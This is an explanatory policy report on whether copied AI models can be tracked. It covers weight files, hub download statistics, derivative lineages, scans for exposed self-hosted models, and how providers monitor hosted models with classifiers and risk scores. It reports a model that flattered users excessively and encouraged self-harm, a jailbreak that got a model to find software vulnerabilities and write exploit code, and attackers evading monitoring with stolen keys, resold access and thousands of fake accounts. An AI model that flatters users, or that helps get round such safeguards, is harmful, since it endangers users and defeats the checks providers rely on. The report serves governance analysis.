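# Copied AI Models: Can Their Use Be Tracked, and How Much Copying Should Be Allowed?

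## What does it mean to copy a model, and to track its use?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that calculates with them. During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights against examples until the outputs become useful. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is an ordinary computer file, or a folder of them, and anyone who has it can copy, alter and run it without telling the developer.

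Most people who use AI never hold such a file. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, whose weights stay on servers that the provider controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. For instance, the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model, which has a trillion of them, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Developers often call such releases "open source", which usually overstates what they share. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information on training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This omission hardly matters for copying, since the weights are enough to run a model and to change it. Mozilla estimates that the best open models lag the best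 closed ones by about four months on average.

Developers publish weights on model hubs, which are websites for sharing and downloading models. The most prominent is Hugging Face, where *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models.

People who download a model often rework it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, such as legal drafts or texts in a minority language. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Both produce a derivative, which is a model made by changing the weights of another. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the file is smaller and the model runs on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality. The result is still a copy, though a compressed one. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It transfers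 abilities without copying any weights, so a hosted model can be distilled too.

### Why a copy costs so little

The size of a model's file follows from a short formula, in which "parameters" means, near enough, the number of weights:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes 140 gigabytes (GB). Quantised to 4 bits per parameter, it takes 35 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026), a teaching page on machine-learning hardware, gives the same two figures for a model from Meta. A 35 GB file fits on a cheap memory stick and downloads in about 47 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

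The formula is also roughly right for very large models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) calls it the world's largest open-weight model. The company's description page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they should fill 1.4 terabytes (TB). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that the download was 1.56 TB, which fits on one consumer hard disk. That size works out at about 4.5 bits per parameter, which is unsurprising because 4-bit formats also store some scaling numbers, and developers tend to keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

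Running a model of that size takes much more hardware than storing it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At 8 bits per weight, it fills 405 GB of memory and needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which then cost roughly $25,000 each, so the chips alone come to about $200,000. At the original 16 bits, it needs eleven chips. A much smaller model, a distilled version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer. Newer designs need less computation. Kimi K3, according to Leung, uses only about 50 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, but a machine running it still has to store all 2.8 trillion. Many people could therefore keep a copy of a very large model without having a machine able to run it at a useful speed.

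### Four things that tracking can mean

Holding a copy of a model is therefore different from running it, and someone who wants to "track" a model may want to know about either, or about something else. It helps to distinguish four questions.

| | Hosted model | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Possession:** who holds a copy? | The provider and its partners, unless someone steals the file | Nobody has a full list; a hub sees only downloads from its own site |
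| **Lineage:** which model does this one descend from? | The provider's own records answer this | An investigator can sometimes tell by examining the descendant |
| **Deployment:** where does it run? | On servers the provider chose | On any suitable machine, with no duty to tell the developer |
| **Use:** what do people do with it? | The provider can log requests and answers | Only whoever runs the copy can see |

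Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on customer letters, quantises it and uploads the result to a hub under a new name. A student downloads that version and gives it to a friend on a memory stick. The hub may have a record of the firm and the student, but it has none of the friend. The firm may have named the parent model on its page. If it did not, somebody with the file could still look for traces of the original. Nobody else can see that the friend is running the model on a laptop, or what the friend asks it.

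Download counts are a poor substitute for a list of who holds copies of a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) mention in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That figure overcounts holders when one company's servers download the same file repeatedly, perhaps a thousand times, and undercounts them when people share a downloaded file, which may reach a thousand others.

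Lineage is easier to track than the rest once a model has been published, because the evidence is in the file itself. Casper and colleagues describe the task as finding out what a given model is and how it has been changed since its release. An investigator may look for a watermark, which is a signal the developer deliberately put into the model or its outputs, or for a fingerprint, which is a pattern in the weights or behaviour that identifies the model or its derivatives. Both methods require access to the suspect model, or at least to its outputs, and neither reveals how many other copies exist.

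When a developer publishes a model's weights, the greatest loss is control over its use. The provider of a hosted model can run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is before the service begins, and can then watch for abuse and close accounts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once weights are published, developers can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. Their statement is somewhat more credible because the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and has little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

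Even when the developer can't see how its model is used, a hosting company may be able to. Many users of open-weight models lack the chips to run them, so they go through such a company, which can observe them about as well as the provider of a closed model could. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish this from copies on a user's own hardware, which they call less monitorable or not monitorable at all.

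### Why uranium is easier to account for

Governments have controlled some dangerous goods for decades by keeping count of them, and the example writers on AI policy turn to most readily is enriched uranium. States declare their stocks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and its inspectors check that the earlier stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals what is there now. In 2023, inspectors found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tons of natural uranium were missing from the place where Libya had declared them, the South China Morning Post reported. The agency's unit for how much should cause alarm is the "significant quantity", which people commonly take to mean roughly the material for one bomb. Moore (2025) discusses this unit in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

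None of this applies to weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory afterward. A threshold quantity makes no sense either, because a single copy has all the model's abilities and can be copied any number of times. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that centrifuges enriching uranium to weapons grade scatter characteristic particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance, while AI has no obvious equivalent. The nuclear comparison fits hardware better, since inspectors could in principle count specialised chips as they count uranium, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens an AI chip to a single centrifuge. But according to the same paper, the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel, because it lets one person of moderate expertise skip the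 enormous computation that training required.

Uranium accounting is imperfect. The IAEA (2025) stated that by early September of that year Iran had sent it no accountancy reports on its safeguarded facilities since the military attacks on them. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reports that inspectors still could not verify the stock months later. But they knew how much they were looking for, which the agency put at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% (CFJC Today). Someone may have moved or hidden that material, but nobody could have copied it.

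### Why publication runs one way

A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Özcan and colleagues say that open models come with "no undo button", and Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that if the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI would have had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already held. A provider can also fix a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas corrected open weights help only the people who install them.

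A hub can still take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misuse, but no barrier to a determined person if someone has kept the file or posted it elsewhere. So the one-way rule holds only if somebody copied the model before the hub removed it. Somebody will have copied a model with millions of downloads, but may not have copied an obscure one.

### The range between closed and open

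*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with data and code included. Four arrangements matter most for tracking. When a provider hosts a model for the general public, it can see what people do with it. When it hosts the model for vetted users, it also knows who they are. With a gated download, the developer approves applicants before they receive the file, so it knows the first holders but no one after them. Solaiman judged gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because recipients can pass the weights on, though it does create some obstacle. With a free download, the developer has no list even of the first holders.

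A developer can also move along this range through staged release, which means widening access step by step, with testing between steps, before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, which it released in four sizes over nine months. In 2022, Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Staged release seems to have become rare among developers of open models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of it, though some developers may have done it without reporting it.

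Some more unusual arrangements fall in between. In split deployment, the user's device runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest, so no user has the whole model. Casper and colleagues note that sending data between the two slows the model down, and that researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Developers could also publish the weights in encrypted form and let users run the model without decrypting them, but existing methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

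*Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, refined the older gradient by separating availability (whether a developer has released a component) from access (whether people can use it). Access depends on resourcing (the chips and money to run it), technical usability (the skill required and the convenience of the interface) and utility (whether it does what people need, in a language they speak). A free model that needs $200,000 worth of chips may reach fewer people than a closed chatbot with an easy-to-use web page. Access also matters for tracking, because the larger the model, the more of its users must rent machines, and the companies that rent them out might notice signs of its use.

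*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless describes open-weight models as enabling "unmonitorable misuse". The first question is whether tracking copied models is infeasible, and whether it is equally infeasible for possession, lineage, deployment and use. If it is infeasible, even in part, the second question is how much copying governments and developers should allow when they cannot see what happens to the copies. Free copying benefits research, privacy and competition, and its dangers depend on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools.

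## How well can use be tracked while a model stays on its provider's servers?

A provider that hosts a model receives every request before the model can answer it, so it can record, examine and refuse requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts its model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. But a provider does not necessarily use these powers well, so a fair judgement of copied models has to compare them with what providers actually achieve with hosted ones.

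### From the account to the suspension

Tracking starts with an account. A customer usually registers with an email address and a means of payment. Programs reach the model through an application programming interface (API), so a customer who builds software on the model also gets an API key, a secret string of characters that the software sends with each request to show which account to charge. The provider can then store requests and answers under that account.

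Staff cannot read millions of conversations, so providers use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. They check the user's requests and the model's responses, and block exchanges that look dangerous. The user gets a notice, and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, handles the request. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material, but programmers have more of their legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which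 are techniques for bypassing safeguards.

An attack may consist of hundreds of requests that each look innocent, so Anthropic also analyses patterns of use afterwards. For hackers, it calculates a risk score from three signals: the threat profile of the person or group, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. The score combines activity in the Claude chatbot, in the programming tool Claude Code and through the API with the classifiers' results and intelligence from outside the company. Investigators can start with the highest scores, suspend the accounts and inform the authorities.

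### What Anthropic could see from the inside

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, retells several of them. In the most extensive one, somebody using the name "JackPoterz", whose behaviour resembled Russian state espionage, attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The victims could in principle find the malicious software on their machines, but Anthropic could also see how the attacker kept it working. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the software and, if so, changed and rebuilt it. An analyst with only the samples would have seen a series of new versions and had to guess why the software kept changing.

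Another group, which included undergraduates at a Chinese university, had Claude search for flaws in the built-in software of network equipment around the clock. One of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about) in one month. People can do this kind of research on their own equipment without touching a victim's network, so the group's AI provider may have been the only outsider able to notice it until the group used one of the flaws.

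A provider can also use its logs to see how people and the model divided the work. The professional association ISACA reports that in an earlier campaign by a Chinese-backed group, Claude carried out 80–90% of each operation, and humans stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. A victim's records would contain the commands that reached its network, but probably not whether a person or a model had chosen them.

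These cases are good evidence of what a provider can see, but not of how much misuse it catches. Anthropic selected them, has an interest in appearing vigilant, and says they are not typical misuse. Nobody outside the company can tell what share of misuse it missed. Only one case, which involved distillation, concerned its Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards on those models may be the reason, but Fable 5 was also on general release for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered.

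Detection often came late, too. JackPoterz had already taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency before being detected. Hackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters took about 34 hours to complete one breach, which exposed access tokens from more than 40 companies' cloud accounts. In another case, they used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Investigators who start the following week can identify the account and warn the victims, but only an automatic block could stop an attack that fast.

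### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to control access by nationality, which its systems could not do. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strong safeguards described above. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

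On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered that no foreign person have access to either model without a licence. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that it even covered Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone three days after releasing them. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, whatever its legal standing.

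Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the Amazon report with the government. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If these findings are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, though Anthropic had a commercial reason to want that result. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless programming requests.

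On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations, which according to GovConWire operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. The public had been without Fable 5 for almost nineteen days, after having it for only three. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One criterion is marginal risk, or how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow.

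The episode shows how much control hosting gives a provider. Anthropic withdrew a model from all its users in an evening and later restored it with a better safeguard. The episode also showed how little Anthropic knew about those users. An email address, a bank card and an internet connection may suggest where a customer is, but not which passport the customer holds. A French engineer in Boston and an American colleague at the next desk look much the same to Anthropic, and one company account may serve hundreds of people of both nationalities. An order to cut off a list of named accounts would have been far easier to obey. To obey this one without cutting off everyone, Anthropic would have needed to check every user's identity papers in advance.

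Using this power can also drive customers away. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the shutdown showed foreign governments and businesses that they can lose access to American AI overnight. China's Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, which Graylin and Rosenwasser regard as a response to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day.

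### Resold and stolen access

Even a provider that checks its customers carefully may not know who is using their accounts. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). A reseller obtains access to a hosted model and charges other people to send requests through it. The provider's records then lead to the reseller, or to whoever's name the reseller used. The quoted passage is evidence that attackers buy access this way, but it gives no figures for how often they do. It also suggests that resold access and open-weight models are alternatives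 for some attackers.

Others use stolen keys. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found such keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. In these cases the provider's records point to the victim of the theft, who may also be billed for the use.

A stolen key hides who is using a model, but the provider can still see the activity because the requests pass through its servers. A classifier can block the requests, and the provider can cancel the key, so the attacker has to get another key. Anthropic's September report describes a lone activist who used stolen keys to attack European political parties. Anthropic found and disrupted the operation.

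False accounts create a similar problem on a larger scale. Otto reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 of them to collect Claude's answers for distillation, making nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. That is about 850 per account, which a programming tool in heavy but legitimate use might also reach. A limit on each account would therefore not necessarily have caught the operators, and Anthropic had to work out that the accounts were connected.

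### Applications in between

Many people use a hosted model without an account with its provider. A company that builds a tutoring app, for instance, may send all its pupils' questions to the model under one API key. The provider sees the questions but can't tell the pupils apart unless the company adds a label for each one. If a pupil asks for something dangerous, the provider can warn the company or cut off the whole app, but it needs the company's help to identify the pupil.

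Users can also reach a model through a cloud company. Anthropic offers Fable 5 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's description of the risk score mentions only its own three channels, so the score may not reflect what an attacker does through a cloud company.

Sometimes the users don't know about the intermediary's arrangement. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. One request contained surveillance footage of a person being tracked, and the user who submitted it was probably affiliated with China's military. Anthropic could therefore see sensitive material from a user who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. It argued that the two companies' conduct was probably inconsistent with privacy laws and their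 own terms of service.

### What inspection costs in privacy

Customers' requests can include medical questions, legal disputes and unpublished business plans, some of which contain information about people who never used the model. The provider has to inspect everyone's requests to find the few that are abusive, and if abuse is rare, even a good classifier will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is part of an attack, and that a classifier flags 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 99 of every 100 conversations it passes to a human reviewer would be harmless. Providers can reduce false alarms by looking for patterns across many requests, but this means storing more of what people write, and stored conversations can leak or be obtained by the police.

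Some business customers avoid this by agreeing with the provider that it will not store their requests. A classifier may still examine each request as it arrives. But if the provider keeps nothing, an investigator cannot reread a conversation when a victim complains a month later, and it is harder to spot a harmful pattern across requests that each look harmless. The provider could keep the classifier's results and delete the text, but an investigator would then know only that something looked wrong, not what it was. The provider keeps little record of what these customers do, but it normally knows who they are because they sign a contract. It does not know who is using a stolen key, although it does have a record of that person's requests.

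Tracking of copies should therefore be compared with what a provider can do on its own servers, where it can examine nearly every request, at least briefly, and stop an account or a whole model within hours. But the provider often doesn't know who is sending the requests, and it discovers some serious abuse only after the damage is done. A criminal using a bought key may be almost as anonymous as one running a copy at home, but the provider can still cancel the key.

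## What can outsiders learn about copies that nobody controls?

Outsiders have to infer what people do with published weights from records that others keep for their own reasons, such as a hub's server statistics or a security company's scans of the internet. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) imagine a regulator trying to find out how widely people use an open-weight image model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The regulator can look at where the model is offered, who downloads it, how people modify it and what the resulting images look like. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, say that identifying which of these signals would reveal misuse is an open problem.

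### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Its download counter is the usual measure of how far a model has spread. A large model consists of many files, and counting a request for each of them would make a model in fifty pieces look fifty times as popular as it is. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company instead counts requests for one "query file", by default a small settings file called config.json. Both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which return only details about it, add to the total. A program that checks whether its copy is up to date can therefore register as a download without transferring any weights. For GGUF, a file format common among people who run quantised models at home,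 the company counts every file, so someone who copies a page with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads.

Software also downloads models that nobody intends to use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automatic tests keep downloading a small old model called OPT-125M. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, so they could use its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For many comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software accounts for so many of those.

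Other habits lower the download count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a company can download a model once and install it on a thousand servers. Cloud companies keep their own stored copies, and some people use other hubs, such as China's ModelScope. Downloads can also fall while people keep using a model, because those who already have the file don't need to download it again.

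Even lifetime download totals are hard to rely on. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, puts 85.6% of the hub's 2.96 million models below 200 lifetime downloads, leaving only about 426,000 with 200 or more. A lifetime total should never fall, so either the two counts follow different rules or many models have left the hub. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user of Hugging Face's forum who saved the totals every day reported that the "all-time" figure for several models had dropped overnight.

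The developer of a model can learn a little more than the public. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a log that large customers can pay for. Each line records one request, with the time, the country, the region or city, and a scrambled code in place of the user's identity or internet address. Since the same user should normally get the same code, the developer can estimate how many different people or machines downloaded the model and roughly where they were, but can't recover their names from the codes. The log is the best evidence of possession that a developer is likely to get for an openly available model, but it doesn't track copies that people make and share after downloading it.

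### Three Chinese shares

The most quoted statistic about open models, the Chinese share of downloads, shows most clearly how much the choice of method matters. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% for the year before March 2026, ahead of every other country. Longpre and colleagues found 17.1% for the year to August 2025. Lambert and Brand's totals for March 2026 are 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones, which makes the Chinese share about 56%.

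Growth explains some of the difference, since Chinese downloads rose almost twelvefold in the year to March 2026 by Lambert and Brand's count. But that count covered only about 1,500 leading language models, and left out the image generators and small models for sorting search engine text that Longpre and colleagues included. Longpre and colleagues also credited many downloads to whoever had uploaded the file. In their ranking, lmstudio-community, a volunteer group that repackages other developers' models, received 16.4% of recent downloads, almost as much as all of China. If someone downloaded the group's quantised version of Alibaba's Qwen, the download would have counted towards the group's total instead of Alibaba's. China's 17.1% is therefore probably too low as a measure of how many people run Chinese models, though it may be about right as a measure of whose uploads people download.

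These totals mostly describe small models. According to the summer figures in 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Concerns about misuse centre on the largest models. A few hundred companies running one of them could serve millions of people while hardly affecting the hub's statistics.

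### Family trees

Hub records are better at showing what people build on. Someone who uploads a derivative can name its parent in a tag on the model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models and used these tags to draw family trees. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct children, five fine-tuned and the rest quantised. Only two of the eighteen have descendants.

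The trees also show how quickly a developer's conditions weaken as others build on a model. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes contrary to the terms of the original. Documentation also gets shorter and is more often generated automatically, and about a third of all models had no descriptive page. The trees leave out any derivative whose maker didn't name the parent in its tag.

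Counts of derivatives depend on definitions as much as counts of downloads do. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. The company's autumn report put the number at more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own team claimed more than 300,000 in August. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage a model for home use, but they still found a jump in June 2024 that they attribute mostly to spam.

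Researchers who stick to one definition can still use the tags to answer specific questions. A South Korean think tank, Rockbridge Network Korea, looked at the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports that 49.3% of them descended from Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023, while 35.9% descended from American models and 14.9% from South Korean ones. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has an interest in this result, but the think tank that did the count is South Korean, and anyone can repeat the count from public records. It covers only published models, so it would miss a version of Qwen that a Korean bank fine-tuned for its own staff and had no reason to upload.

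### Scanning the internet for running copies

Hub records don't show whether anybody runs the model, but researchers can look for computers that respond to requests over the internet. Ollama, for example, is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, it responds only to requests from the same machine, but the machine's owner can open it to the whole internet, deliberately or by mistake. A scanner sends short requests to huge numbers of internet addresses and notes which ones reply the way Ollama does. The reply usually lists the installed models.

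SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports the largest such search, which the security company ran with Censys, a firm that continually maps the internet. In 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct hosts (machines reachable at an internet address) in 130 countries. The scanners saw 36% of the hosts exactly once, while about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than a hundred times each and produced about three quarters of the observations, so the total doesn't show how many machines were running at once. It may also count one home computer several times, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses now and then.

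Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives a much smaller figure, 21,100 hosts with Ollama on a single day in September 2025. More than half were on one of Amazon's networks, and most of Amazon's hosts seemed to offer 49 or more services at once, which hardly any real computer does. Censys concluded that many were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Removing the suspicious hosts left 10,600. Censys then sent each one two harmless questions, such as "What is your purpose?", and 1,500 answered at least one.

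The number of exposed copies of Ollama is 1,500, 10,600, 21,100 or 175,108, depending on how one defines it. These figures are less contradictory than they look. The long study made 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day, which is close to the 21,100 that Censys saw in one day before it removed decoys, known as honeypots. SentinelLABS mentions no filter for honeypots, so its total probably includes a good many. The count also depends on which ports a scan checks. Every internet address has 65,535 of these numbered entry points. Ollama normally uses port 11434, but Censys found over a quarter of its hosts on other ports, which a scan of 11434 alone would have missed.

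A scan is evidence that models are deployed, and it gives some detail about what kind they are. On the hosts that SentinelLABS observed, the most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, consistently in that order. Of the model files, 72% used 4-bit quantisation, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which suits a good home computer. Almost half the hosts offered models that could call other software, for instance to run code. These details come from the data a server returns about itself, which are more reliable than a model's answers about itself. One host's response to Censys identified the model as ChatGPT, "based on the GPT‑4 architecture", although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights.

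Outsiders can often find a host without being able to identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16–19% of hosts, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. That figure probably understates the difficulty, because even when a scan traces a host to a telephone company's home broadband network, only the company knows which household had the address that day.

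The scan also misses everyone who installed Ollama and kept its default settings, because those copies are not exposed to the internet. Nobody has a good estimate of how many private copies there are for each exposed one, so either count, 10,600 or 175,000, is evidence that self-hosting is common but can't be used to calculate how common it is.

### Traffic through routers

Many people use open-weight models without running them on their own computers. Some do so through a router, a service that gives customers one account for models from many developers and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. OpenRouter, the best-known router, counts the tokens (fragments of words) that models read and write. Its statistics therefore measure use more directly than download counts, which include models that people download but never use.

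Lambert and Brand obtained OpenRouter's figures for the ten most-used open models of each month. Chinese models' share of the tokens handled by these ten rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero because no Meta model was still in the top ten, though some may still have been in use. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that by the summer of 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, in a ranking that included closed models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. On Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, open models handled nearly a third of all AI requests in June.

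OpenRouter's ranking is good evidence of what its customers choose, but poor evidence of what the world uses. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data for their own study but decided against it, objecting that it has a limited selection of models and users and leans towards models that people can't get through an API elsewhere. A large company that uses Claude or GPT heavily will often buy direct, so its traffic doesn't appear in the data. Many of OpenRouter's customers presumably came because they wanted to compare prices.

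Lambert and Brand reply, in effect, that the available measures correlate strongly and show the same trends. Downloads, new derivatives and router traffic do all show the rise of Chinese models, but the sources disagree about individual developers, so a policymaker who asked which open model matters most would get a different answer from each. Qwen leads by far in downloads, with 942 million by March 2026. DeepSeek led on OpenRouter in January with 31.1% of tokens, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi. On the exposed hosts, the leader was Meta's Llama, which had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Plausible reasons are that Qwen comes in many small sizes that hobbyists and automatic tests download repeatedly, that DeepSeek's large models need rented hardware, and that a server set up with Llama may go on running it for years.

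The accuracy of a router's records also depends on the honesty of the companies it sends requests to. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, so the model named in a request isn't always the one that answered it.

### Counting derivatives made for harm

People post many of the models they make for harmful purposes on hubs and similar public websites. Mai and colleagues cite a count of 35,000 publicly posted variants that could generate images of particular people without their consent. Such variants are often LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust some of a model's weights. A person can make a LoRA on a home computer from a few pictures and share it separately from the model it modifies. Researchers find these files through their declared parent models, download counts and the sample images that makers upload to advertise them.

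The figure of 35,000 is a count of products on display. It can't be used to work out the number of images or victims, because an add-on may have one user or thousands. The count also excludes general models that can produce such images without an add-on. Mai and colleagues warn that many of the signals are self-reported and easy to falsify, and that they disappear when people move their files to private forums or messaging channels. So if a platform banned such models and the count fell by half, a regulator could not tell whether people had stopped making them or had only stopped advertising them.

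Outsiders can also learn about demand from the websites that serve it. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that websites for "nudifying" pictures of real people receive over 40 million unique visitors a month, and other researchers have mapped the hosting and payment companies that such sites rely on. These sites have operators, whom the authorities can in principle find. Someone who does the same thing with a downloaded model doesn't visit such a site or pay anyone, so this kind of evidence misses them.

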